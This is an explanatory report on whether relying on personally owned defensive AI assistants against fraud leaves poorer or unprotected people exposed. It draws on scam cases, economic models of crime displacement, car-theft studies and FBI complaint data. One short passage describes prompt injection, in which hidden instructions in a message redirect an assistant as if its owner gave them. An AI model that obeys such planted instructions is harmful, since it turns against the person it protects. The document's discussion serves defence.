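# Who is left unprotected when safety depends on personally owned defensive AI

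## What personally owned defensive AI is and where else protection can sit

Personally owned defensive AI is an AI assistant or agent that a person owns, subscribes to or controls, and that detects or blocks fraud, manipulation or cyberattacks on that person's behalf. An agent here means an AI system that can plan and carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Several technologists and consumer advocates want everyone to have one, because AI has made it cheaper to deceive people and break into their devices. But some people won't have one, and others will have a worse one. How much that matters depends partly on what else protects them, such as a bank, a phone carrier or a government.

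In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a 69-year-old retired music teacher in Dover, Florida, answered a call from an unfamiliar number and heard what she thought was her daughter, sobbing that she had been in an accident. A man claiming to be a police officer then told Brightwell that her daughter had hit a pregnant woman's car and needed a $15,000 bond in cash. Brightwell withdrew the money, put it in a cardboard box and waited in her driveway for a courier. The callers then rang back for $30,000 more. This time her 16-year-old grandson opened a locator app, saw that his mother was at work, and contacted one of her friends, who advised Brightwell to stop talking to the callers. AARP, the American association for older people, tells the story in *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026). Malwarebytes, a security company, adds in *‘Car crash victim’ calls mother for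 help and $15K bail money* that the caller had told her not to explain the withdrawal to her bank, and that the money was the savings of a recently retired couple.

The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) lists the call as an AI incident, though the evidence in these accounts that the voice was cloned is Brightwell's certainty about what she heard. This type of fraud is also not typical, since AARP's helpline took about 700 reports of family impersonation in 2025, compared with 20,400 of criminals posing as businesses or government. But such calls continue. In May 2026, Bitdefender, another security company, reported that a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area had lost about $5,400 after hours on the phone with fake kidnappers.

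An assistant listening on Brightwell's phone could have checked the number against her contacts, matched the story to a known scam script, looked up her daughter's location or called her daughter at work, and shown Brightwell the answer before she left for the bank. Her grandson did roughly this, but only after she had already made a payment. Many older people already rely on someone they know for this kind of checking. Gwern's essay *Guardian Angels* (2026) describes a great-aunt who no longer trusts herself with the telephone and screens everything through her daughter.

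### What AI changes for the attacker

Brightwell's case was authorised payment fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. AI makes impersonation easier. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, whose company Pindrop sells voice security, told AARP that cloning a voice took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and now takes three seconds of audio. His team had eavesdropped for years on a scam call centre in West Africa. In 2024, AI-generated voices replaced those of its 12 employees, so the centre could place more calls without hiring anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases.

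Manipulation means influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. A sales chatbot or a propaganda account can do it without stealing anything. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to AI systems, and by 9 points after talking to other people. Some studies find that tailoring a message to its target adds about three points of persuasion, while others find little or no effect. Writing the message was often not the expensive part, since distributing it can cost more. Of the three threats, manipulation has the least evidence of harm outside the laboratory.

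In cyberattacks, which break into devices, accounts and networks, AI mainly replaces the attacker's skill. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not have written them, and an AI developer reported in November 2025 that one attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. AI also compiles profiles of individuals and uses them to draft spear phishing, which is a fraudulent message written for one named person. A personal AI assistant can catch the message, but it can do much less about a flaw in the phone's software, which usually only the manufacturer can repair.

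### How a defensive assistant works

The assistant first needs access to information such as calls, texts, email, web pages, and perhaps bank transactions. That access is also a privacy risk, so several of the proposals below would run the assistant on the owner's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

Next it judges whether the message is an attack by comparing it with known attack patterns and with facts it can check, such as where the daughter is. It can miss an attack or mistake a genuine emergency for one, and an owner who gets enough false alarms will switch it off.

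The assistant's next step, warning the user, may be its weakest. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent, so viewers still missed most of them. A label is cruder than an assistant that says "your daughter is at the hospital where she works", but even that warning has to compete with a sobbing voice, and the caller can coach the victim to ignore it, as Brightwell's caller coached her about the bank.

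Last, the assistant blocks or acts: it ends the call, holds a payment or alerts a relative. It needs its owner's permission and a working connection to the phone system or the bank, and phone companies and banks can refuse to connect it. The power to act also makes the assistant worth attacking. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message and the AI system follows them as if they came from its owner. Gwern thinks general chatbots will stay vulnerable because the text they read can always redirect them, and proposes training each model to emulate one particular user, for whom obeying a stranger's instructions would be absurd. Gwern has founded a company to build this, but no test yet supports the security claim.

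### With the individual, the intermediary or the public

The best-known argument for equipping individuals comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers without handing more power to central authorities. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he counted fraud and misinformation among the things to defend against. He objected that the usual remedies presuppose an authority that knows true from false and imposes its view on everyone. This objection is stronger for misinformation than for fraud. Buterin grants that any reasonable person would call some things a scam, though he adds that there is a wide grey area and that some Bitcoin enthusiasts would call Ethereum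 a scam.

By July 2025 Buterin was arguing that individuals need locally running AI "explicitly loyal to them", and that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes both lines and disputes the second. Kokotajlo points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible, and says the choice between armour and policing should be made case by case. Kokotajlo's main worry is superintelligent AI, but the analogy fits fraud reasonably well, because fraud can involve people whom police could catch, such as whoever drove to Brightwell's house to collect the box. In the same discussion the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defensive AI would arrive in time, and asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis.

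Buterin's picture of a well-defended society is less individualist than the slogan. In his story set in 2042, a new virus reaches a city. One resident with an immune condition has a personal assistant that picks the safest restaurants. Most residents do nothing at first and rely on the filtered air in their buildings. The outbreak dies out after 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions. Shared infrastructure provides most of the protection, and the personal assistant is an extra for someone who knows they are at risk.

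In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) address a different threat, mainly manipulation by legitimate businesses. They expect companies such as Google and Meta to supply most people's agents, and expect these "platform agents" to serve the companies through surveillance, steering and lock-in. An "agent advocate" would instead answer only to its user, as a lawyer represents one client. They concede that agent advocates do nothing about people who use agents for fraud or cybercrime, and might even embolden them. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that starts on the user's side may not stay there. Because they doubt that strong enough models will run on people's own devices for some time, they ask for a good deal of public support: broad public access to computing power and to models that platforms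 do not own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out outside agents.

*Building Consumer Agency*, from the American product-testing and advocacy organisation Consumer Reports, offers a similar thought experiment in which everyone has a "personal consumer advocate" bound by a duty of loyalty. It distinguishes agents that work for you from agents that work on you. Part of the advocate's appeal is that it might strengthen consumers even where regulators fail them. None of these proposals specifies who would get the technology first, but Gwern writes that the product would start with power users such as chief executives and researchers, "moving downwards as it is refined".

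Protection can also sit with an intermediary, meaning a bank, phone carrier, platform or device maker through which an attack or a payment passes. An intermediary sees thousands of attacks where a customer sees one, and it can supply built-in protection, which is on by default so that nobody has to choose or buy it. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues against leaving protection to users. Her group reported in October 2025 that Meta had taken $49 million from scammers for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which faked politicians promoted things like bogus stimulus cheques (Meta says it has reduced scams significantly). AARP also describes the case of David Amron, a surgeon who found a fake video of himself on Facebook selling a $50 cream, which some of his own patients bought. An assistant on Amron's phone could not have removed the video, which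 took months to get down even though Facebook could have removed it on the first day.

Buterin himself turns to better-resourced parties when he discusses legal liability. He argues that individual users may have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, so the law should also give someone with resources a reason to take care. He is discussing AI catastrophes, but the same reasoning applies to bank fraud. The main worries about this approach are that Meta earns money from the advertisements it would have to refuse, and that it would lead to stronger policing by platforms, which Kapoor and colleagues fear.

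The remaining option is public provision, in which a government or other public body supplies protection free to everyone or to those who need it. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility of a public-option AI agent and discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled, as a matter of justice, to a good enough agent. They present both as research questions and warn that governments have a mixed record with digital services, and that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Bengio and colleagues give an economic reason for public funding. The benefits of a better-protected society spread so widely that no single company or person has enough reason to pay for them.

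### Adaptation, resilience and the protection gap

All these proposals assume that attackers will have capable AI, so they aim to limit the damage it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread rather than restricting the capability itself. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. They trace a chain from the harmful use of an AI system to the initial harm and then the wider impact, and place one kind of intervention before each stage. With spear phishing, a company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find, defend against it by training staff and flagging suspicious mail, and remedy it by making whatever the thief steals less damaging.

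Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly to mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and conclude that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". They found little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harms, and note that the right measure varies with place, language and income. A defence that works on average can therefore still miss the people who most need it.

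The same chain gives a way to measure who is worse off. A person's expected harm over a year is roughly a product:

harm = attacks received × share of attacks that succeed × how much each success hurts

Avoidance lowers the first factor, defence the second and remedy the third. The protection gap is the difference in harm between groups that arises because some have effective protection and others do not. Measuring it fairly means comparing people who differ only in their protection. If criminals prefer rich targets, rich people with good protection might lose more money than poor people with less, and a raw comparison would show no gap or a reversed one.

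Expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds and the cost of a success, so it can change even when nobody's defences do. In an invented example, two people each receive 100 attempts a year, and a success costs $15,000. One attempt in 2,000 succeeds against the first person, and one in 10,000 against the second, who has a good assistant. Their expected losses are $750 and $150, a gap of $600. If attackers turn from protected people to unprotected ones, which is called displacement, the first person might receive 150 attempts while the second still receives 100. The first person's expected loss then rises to $1,125 and the gap to $975. If widespread protection instead makes attacks less profitable and attempts halve for everyone, the first person's expected loss falls to $375 and the gap to $300. This benefit to unprotected people from other people's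 assistants is called spillover protection.

Dollars are also a poor measure of the last factor. Losing fifteen thousand dollars would mean an unpleasant year for a salaried surgeon, but for the Brightwells it meant losing their savings, with no wages to replace them.

### Three ways assistants can be unequal

The second factor needs finer categories than "has an assistant". In a version of their paper dated August 2026, Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to agents into availability, quality and quantity.

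Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. It depends first on whether a usable product exists where they live, and then on whether they can afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. Some people also choose not to use one, which does not count as a barrier.

Quality covers the underlying model's intelligence, speed, reliability and behavioural tendencies, and its ability to use outside tools. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because an agent without tools can only advise. A defensive assistant with the right tools can hold a suspicious payment instead of only warning about it.

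Quantity is how many agents a person can run. More agents can search more widely and work in parallel, though each added agent helps less when they are much alike. In fraud, quantity probably matters more to attackers, because one competent screener may be enough for a household, while a criminal gains from every extra caller.

People with few other resources are likely to depend more on their agents, so a fault or an outage harms them more than it harms someone who also has, for example, a watchful grandson.

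Under the framework, agents could either widen divides or narrow them. They could narrow them by doing work that once required an expensive expert, such as filling in forms, claiming benefits, spotting deceptive prices or negotiating. ChatGPT's plain-language interface helped it grow quickly in low- and middle-income countries, well beyond the reach of earlier, more technical AI tools. But companies charge more for better tiers, and businesses can use their own agents against consumers. The likely outcome overall, according to the framework, is broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses. Whether that is tolerable for defence depends on how much worse the basic version is, which the framework leaves to future measurement. Unequal quality hardly matters if a free assistant stops nearly everything that a premium one stops, but it matters a great deal if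 attackers tune their messages until they get past the free one.

Each factor in the product needs its own evidence. Economic theory and studies of older crimes bear on how attackers choose their targets. Complaint data, which victims choose to file with an agency such as the FBI, are poor evidence of how often people are attacked, because few people report failed attempts and many are too embarrassed to report losses. Victimisation surveys are better because they ask a sample of the whole population whether anyone has defrauded or attacked them, including in incidents they never reported. Evidence on the success rate comes from surveys of who has a capable assistant, experiments on how often unaided people fall for AI-made deception, and tests of how much a good or mediocre assistant helps. Victim records give the money lost but rarely what share of a person's savings it was, and rules on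 who must reimburse victims also affect how much a loss hurts. All three factors operate together only in deployed products and public programmes, where real attackers can notice the defence and go elsewhere.

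## Theory and older crimes: what one person's protection does to everyone else's risk

If most of a town buys defensive assistants, the people without one may face more crime because criminals turn to them instead (displacement), or less because their neighbors' protection also helps them (spillover). Economists studied both effects long before AI, mostly through theories of burglary and data on car theft. In their work, the result depends heavily on whether criminals can tell who has protection and whether criminals' time is scarce.

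### Iron bars and hidden safes

Charles Clotfelter pointed out in 1978 that one person's reasons to guard against crime differ from those of potential victims as a group. Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) added an explicit account of how thieves respond. It compares iron bars on a window, which a thief can see from the street, with a safe, which a thief finds only after breaking in.

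Bars and safes both reduce what a thief can take from a house. Bars also send the thief to another house, which Shavell calls the diversion effect. If many households add either, burglary earns less everywhere and thieves do less of it, which is the deterrence effect.

Suppose a household spends x on protection, a thief who gets in takes s(x), and the chance of a break-in is r. The household wants to minimise its total cost:

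r·s(x) + x

With a hidden safe, the household's own spending does not change r, so the household spends only until another dollar of protection saves a dollar of expected theft from inside the house. With visible bars it has a reason to spend more, because each dollar also lowers its own r by sending thieves next door. Households choosing together would instead count the fall in r that they all get when all of them spend more.

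People therefore buy less hidden protection than they would agree on as a group, because one more safe hardly changes what thieves earn on average. They may buy too much or too little visible protection, because the owner of the bars counts the diversion of thieves to other houses, which is worth nothing to the group, and ignores the deterrence, which is worth a lot. In Shavell's illustration, one set of bars may almost guarantee that the thief goes elsewhere, while bars on every house might only halve the amount of theft. Using a similar model, Hotte and Van Ypersele conclude more firmly in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime* that visible protection always harms other people, while hidden protection deters criminals generally.

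Owners of hidden protection also have a reason to advertise it. Shavell's example is a car window sticker naming the alarm inside, which works only if people without the alarm cannot get the sticker. The equivalent for an assistant might be a recorded greeting telling callers that an AI is screening the line. Anyone can record that greeting, so it would also help some unprotected people until scammers learned to ignore it.

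Shavell's model has two limits for this question. Its households are identical and buy the same amount of protection, so none is less protected than the rest. Its measure of social welfare also counts theft as a transfer, so the thief's gain cancels the victim's loss. Shavell notes that anyone who rejects this can use the victims' collective standard instead. That standard seems right when thieves take a retired couple's savings.

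### When one person's weakness exposes another

Besides attackers' choices, the way individual efforts combine links one person's protection to another's. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases. Security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in the total-effort case, on whoever does least in the weakest-link case, and on whoever does most in the best-shot case.

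Online fraud has examples of each. The profit from a mass phishing campaign depends on total effort, because each additional protected inbox reduces it slightly. A family is closer to the weakest-link case, since a thief who breaks into a brother's email account can impersonate him to his sister. Protected people therefore have a selfish reason to buy an assistant for a relative. Identifying a new scam number is a best-shot problem, because one good assistant is enough, and people without assistants benefit too if it shares what it finds.

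In Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's 2003 model of interdependent security, one person's failure to protect themselves can also discourage others from doing so. Their main example is an airline that screens its own baggage but also accepts bags from an airline that does not. The same thing could happen with assistants. Suppose an assistant costs $80 a year and removes a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 through your own account. If your brother is well protected, the assistant is worth $100 to you and you buy it. If he is not, and there is a 30 per cent chance that you will lose the money through his account anyway, the assistant is worth only $70 and you don't. You can end up both buying or both going without, and subsidising one of you may be enough to get the other to buy too.

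### When an attack stops paying

Take an attacker who sends the same message to everyone and cannot tell who has an assistant. Let p be the share of people with protection and q the chance that the message succeeds against someone without it. L is the loss, which the attacker pockets, and c is the cost of trying one person. A random recipient is unprotected with probability 1 − p, so the attack pays only while

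(1 − p)·q·L > c

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the coverage at which the attack stops:

p* = 1 − c/(qL)

Suppose q is 0.5 per cent and L is $1,000, so each attempt on an unprotected person earns the attacker $5 on average. If an attempt costs $1, perhaps for a few minutes of a poorly paid caller's time, the attacker breaks even when one recipient in five is unprotected, so p* is 80 per cent. If an automated message cuts the cost to one cent, the attacker breaks even at one in 500, and p* rises to 99.8 per cent. Other people's assistants can therefore protect the last fifth of the population at the higher cost, but almost nobody at the lower one.

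Now suppose instead that attackers can see who has an assistant, and that they can make only a fixed number of attempts because they employ a limited number of callers. They skip the protected people and spread the same number of attempts over everyone else. If a share p of people is protected, each unprotected person receives 1/(1 − p) times as many attempts as before. At 80 per cent coverage that is five times as many, so someone who used to receive 100 attempts a year and lose $500 on average would receive 500 and lose $2,500. Total fraud would not fall, because every attempt would still reach someone unprotected.

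The table shows the number of attempts on each unprotected person, relative to a world without assistants, under these invented figures.

| Share of people protected | Attackers can see who is protected; fixed capacity | Attackers cannot see; $1 an attempt | Attackers cannot see; 1 cent an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

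These results depend on strong assumptions, the most fragile of which is perfect protection. If everyone has an assistant that misses a share m of the attacks that would have worked on an unprotected person, an attacker still earns m·q·L per attempt. The $1 attack then stays profitable only if m is more than 20 per cent, and the one-cent attack only if m is more than 0.2 per cent. An assistant that caught 99 attacks in 100 would therefore be very good for its owner, but the one-cent attack would still be profitable even if everyone had one.

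The sudden drop to zero in the table is also artificial, because real attackers have different costs and those with the highest costs will quit first. In Shavell's model, thieves put in less effort as the average haul shrinks, so some spillover protection begins well before coverage reaches p*. The threshold also depends on the other figures. An attacker who has to give half the money to couriers and launderers stops at 60 per cent coverage instead of 80. But the people who stay unprotected may be easier to fool than average, and if q for them is 1 per cent, the $1 attack continues until coverage reaches 90 per cent.

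The fivefold increase in attempts need not cause a fivefold increase in losses, since a criminal can steal the same savings only once. Attackers' capacity also may not be fixed. An attacker with unlimited cheap capacity already contacts everyone worth contacting, so giving some people assistants frees no caller's time to target the rest. Displacement requires something scarce, such as a skilled caller's hours, a courier to collect the cash or a bank account to receive it. AI has already made callers less scarce, as in the West African call centre that replaced its staff with generated voices, but it has not obviously made couriers less scarce.

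If AI makes attempts cheap and unlimited, spillover protection and displacement should both shrink. People without an assistant would then face roughly the same risk whatever their neighbours bought.

### How scammers choose whom to pursue

Mass fraud usually has a second, more labour-intensive stage, in which somebody has to talk to the people who respond. Scammers cannot tell in advance who will eventually pay, and time spent on anyone who doesn't is wasted. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, modelled how scammers decide whom to pursue in a 2012 paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* Herley argued that an absurd story saves scammers time because it makes everyone except the most credulous stop replying.

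A hypothetical example shows how this protects people. Among 1,000 people, ten would pay $1,000 each if a scammer pursued them, and the other 990 would each waste $20 of the scammer's time. Pursuing everyone brings in $10,000 but wastes $19,800 of time, so the scammer loses money. If the scammer instead opens with a story so implausible that only four of the ten and 20 of the 990 reply, the scam brings in $4,000, wastes $400 and is profitable. The other six of the ten keep their money, though they have no assistant and would have fallen for a better story.

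Assistants make potential victims rarer. In Herley's model, scammers must then become choosier, so the number of potential victims they reach falls faster than the number who exist. This form of spillover protection begins at far less than 80 per cent coverage, but it depends on each conversation costing the scammer $20. If a chatbot can hold the conversation for ten cents, pursuing all 1,000 people wastes only $99, so the scammer has no reason to put anyone off with an absurd story, and all ten potential victims lose their money. AI can also improve how scammers choose targets, by compiling profiles that show who is likely to pay.

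### The same tracker, hidden and advertised

The best natural experiment on visibility comes from Lojack, a car-tracking product sold in two ways. Lojack is a radio transmitter that an installer hides in a car. When the owner reports a theft, someone switches it on remotely and trackers follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had Lojack, so thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

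Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied what happened to car theft as Lojack, a hidden tracker, spread from Massachusetts, where it started in 1986, to 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry the tracker, so any general fall in theft that it causes benefits owners with and without one. They estimated that in central cities every three trackers prevented one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper. The buyer of a tracker received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per cent in Newark after Lojack arrived, though other causes may have contributed. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so car thieves do not seem to have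 moved into burglary or robbery.

Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, explain that Lojack trackers deterred thieves by getting the most active ones arrested. Even if only 2 or 3 per cent of cars carry a tracker, a professional who steals 100 cars a year has an 87 to 95 per cent chance of taking at least one that does. The tracker then leads the police to the workshop that breaks the cars up for parts.

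An assistant that only hangs up on scammers has no comparable effect. If 3 per cent of people had one, the average return in the threshold example would fall only from $5 to $4.85. To work like a hidden tracker, an assistant would have to collect evidence, such as the scammer's number and the account meant to receive the money, and pass it to someone who could make an arrest or freeze the account. Police can rarely arrest a caller in another country the way Boston's police arrested local car thieves, so freezing accounts looks more promising.

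In Mexico, Lojack's arrival harmed some of the people who did not have it. Ford paid to install trackers in selected models in four states, beginning with one minivan model in Jalisco in 2001, and its dealers advertised this in the local media, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect with insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own earlier theft rate and allowed for local trends, because the usual comparison group, states without the programme, would also be affected if thieves crossed state lines.

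Thefts of the cars with trackers fell by 48 per cent, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 cars a year, so roughly 18 per cent of the avoided thefts had moved to those states. The pattern fits a trade in spare parts, in which thieves want particular models and will travel to get them.

The displaced thefts equalled 18 per cent of those prevented, but they were concentrated on a small group of owners. Thieves had previously taken only 42 of these cars a year outside the four states. In the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, theft of the affected models rose by 156 per cent. Displacement can therefore be small relative to the crime prevented and still more than double the risk for the people it affects. If assistants become common and only a small minority goes without, the same could happen to that minority.

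The study found no clear shift of thefts to other models, though it could easily have missed one. It estimates 298 fewer thefts a year of other models in the tracker states, with a standard error of 236. The margin of error includes an increase of 119 thefts, which would cancel the whole benefit to the protected cars.

Another result suggests that people who cannot keep up the payments may still be protected. The tracking service was free for a year and then cost about $100 annually, and only 60 per cent of owners renewed it. Thieves could not tell who had renewed, and the estimated reduction in theft fell only from 51 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the second. Either the owners who kept paying protected those who had stopped, or thieves did not know that the service could lapse. If most owners of a certain phone subscribed to an assistant, the rest might be protected in the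 same way.

### Immobilisers and the owners of older cars

From October 1998 the European Union required every new car to have an engine immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key. The rule quickly spread the device in the Netherlands, from about a fifth of new cars in 1994 to all of them by 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) tracked Dutch thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. Whether a car had an immobiliser depended on its year of manufacture, so once the analysis allows for the car's age and model, the comparison is cleaner than one between people who bought an alarm and people who did not. Comparing those two groups would be misleading because worried or careful people buy more alarms.

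Cars with an immobiliser had a theft rate about half that of cars without one. Some of this gap came from displacement, which raised thefts of the older, unprotected cars by about 30 per cent, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no rise to a rise of two-thirds. (The paper gives 72 per cent for the gap and 26 per cent for the rise because its logarithmic estimates are reported directly as percentages.) The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives an overall reduction in theft of 40 per cent after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700.

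Thieves could not see whether a car had an immobiliser, but they could guess from its number plate and model. Dutch plates show roughly when a car was first registered, and some old models never had the device. Software gives similar clues, since a phone or browser often reveals its version to the sites it visits, and an old version suggests old defences.

Among new cars, the rule helped the owners of cheap ones most. The immobiliser cut theft by about half in the two cheapest segments of the market, compared with 15 to 30 per cent in the others, probably because joyriders steal cheap cars and give up easily, while professionals who want an expensive car find another way to take it. Requiring the device in every new car therefore narrowed the gap in theft risk between cheap and expensive new cars, but for some years widened the gap between new cars and old ones. Replacing nearly all the cars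 on the road takes about 25 years, so someone who could not afford a newer car might have faced the extra risk for a long time.

Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, finds an even larger effect in the United States, where thefts of cars with immobilisers fell by 80 per cent relative to a matched group of other cars. If thieves turned to the cars in the comparison group, however, part of the 80 per cent reflects thefts that were displaced rather than prevented.

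The immobiliser also stayed effective for an unusually long time. Dutch thieves took about ten years to find a practical way round it, by reprogramming the car's electronics. Someone writing scam messages could subscribe to a popular assistant and test drafts against it the same afternoon, so a single version of any assistant is unlikely to provide a decade of protection.

### Burglary during Argentina's crime wave

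Income matters a great deal if people have to buy their own assistants, but car theft reveals little about its role. *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2006) examines income with a model and a survey.

In the model, a fixed number of criminals spread themselves over unprotected households, and a visible security system always works and costs everyone the same. The arithmetic is the same as for the fivefold increase above, except that households now decide whether to buy. Suppose the system costs $500 and an unprotected household has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything it owns. Buying makes sense for households with more than $10,000 to lose. If half of all households buy, the risk to the others doubles to 10 per cent, and buying then makes sense for those with more than $5,000. Households keep buying until the only ones left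 unprotected own too little to justify the price.

Those households end up with the highest risk, but not buying the system makes sense in dollar terms because it costs more than they expect to lose. This calculation ignores that losing $4,000 is harder on a household when it is the last of their money.

In 2002, Di Tella and colleagues surveyed 500 households in and around Buenos Aires and asked them to recall crimes since 1990, a period in which recorded property crime in the city had nearly tripled. Between 1990 and 1994, robbers broke into the homes of 11 per cent of the richer half and 5 per cent of the poorer half. In 2001 alone, they broke into the homes of 9 per cent of the richer half and 12 per cent of the poorer half. Because the periods differ in length, comparing the two groups within each period is more informative than comparing either group's rates over time.

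Over the same years, the richer half added much more protection than the poorer half. The share hiring private guards rose by 16 percentage points among the richer half and 8 among the poorer, and the share with alarms rose by 15 and 6 points. Street robbery, by contrast, rose by similar amounts in both groups. Money buys little protection against it, and rich and poor alike could leave their jewellery at home and avoid dark places.

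All this is consistent with displacement but does not establish it. Di Tella and colleagues calculate from the measured effect of alarms and guards that break-ins at poorer homes should have risen by about three points. Break-ins there rose by seven, and Di Tella and colleagues conjecture that the difference came from burglars deterred from richer homes.

Ronconi (2010), in *Comment on "Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave"*, offers another explanation. Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, and a cheap cocaine residue called paco was spreading through the shantytowns around Buenos Aires, so the new burglars may have been less sophisticated people who robbed their neighbours. Ronconi also points out that only a quarter of the richer households had alarms, and asks why a burglar who found an alarm would go to a poor house when so many rich houses had none. This second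 objection is hard to answer within the model, which assumes that burglars cannot see who is rich. It is weaker for telephone fraud, where a caller working through a list of numbers may not know who is rich.

### From cars and houses to online fraud

Displacement is less automatic in practice than in a model with fixed capacity. Cook and MacDonald cite a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement occurred about as often as the opposite effect, where crime also fell at nearby targets, and it was usually smaller than the direct reduction. One reason is that changing targets takes time and effort, as when a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood. In Mexico, the displacement faded with distance.

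A scammer who reaches an AI assistant only has to dial the next number to find another target. Where scammers' time is scarce, displacement in online fraud could therefore be stronger than those older evaluations suggest.

Whether scammers can tell who has an assistant will depend partly on its design. An assistant that answers the phone in its own voice is as visible as iron bars. One that listens silently and speaks to its owner only when something is wrong is more like the safe, but a determined attacker can still learn from how people respond, since those who reply or pay have revealed that nothing stopped them. Sharon Brightwell's callers collected $15,000 and rang back within hours for $30,000.

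A cheap first message can do this sorting at scale. With the other figures from the threshold example unchanged, an attacker who has to make a $2 phone call to everyone stops when coverage reaches 60 per cent. If a one-cent text message reveals who has no assistant, the attacker calls only those people, earns $3 on each after paying for the call, and can keep making a profit until coverage reaches 99.7 per cent. A design that hides the assistant from the first message, perhaps by sending the same bland reply as an unprotected person's phone, could therefore matter more to other people than to its owner. As Shavell's model would predict, the owner has little reason to pay extra for it.

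Other people's protection can also harm the unprotected even when no attacker changes target. At least 94 per cent of burglar alarms in the United States are false, and Cook and MacDonald report that in 2000 police answered 36 million of them at a public cost of $1.8 billion. Assistants that automatically report every suspicious call could overwhelm the fraud desks that people without assistants rely on. Cook and MacDonald also mention the danger that affluent people who buy effective private protection become less willing to pay for public policing.

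Card fraud is the nearest precedent for displacement online. After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, criminals used fewer counterfeit cards in British shops and more stolen card numbers on the internet and over the phone. But the fraud moved between ways of paying rather than from protected customers to unprotected ones, and online shopping was growing quickly anyway. The studies of cars and burglaries also do not measure how scammers choose among people with and without assistants. A direct test would introduce an assistant in some areas before others and count scam attempts on people who do not have it, before and after their neighbours get it. Phone companies would be well placed to run this test because they carry the calls to both groups.

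## Victim records and surveys: who loses money to fraud today

Without such a test, the best evidence on who is exposed comes from counts of people who have already lost money. These counts show who was losing most before assistants became common, and so who might gain most from having one. They cannot measure the protection gap, because they do not record what protection each victim had.

The complaints that Americans send to the FBI and other agencies make fraud look like a problem mainly for older people with savings. But surveys suggest that Black Americans and people on low incomes lose money more often, and the customer lists of companies that regulators took to court partly support this. Much of the difference comes from who complains and whether one counts victims or dollars.

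### Complaints to the FBI

Anyone can report an online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 it received about a million complaints with total losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of those complaints and reported losing $7.75 billion.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
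| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The bottom row covers everyone aged 60 and over, while most of the others cover ten years, so it was likely to have the most complaints. More than a fifth of complainants gave no age and are missing from the table. The average loss per complaint avoids the problem of unequal age ranges, and it rises with each age group. It still does not show what a typical victim lost, because 12,444 of the older complainants lost more than $100,000 each, which raises the average.

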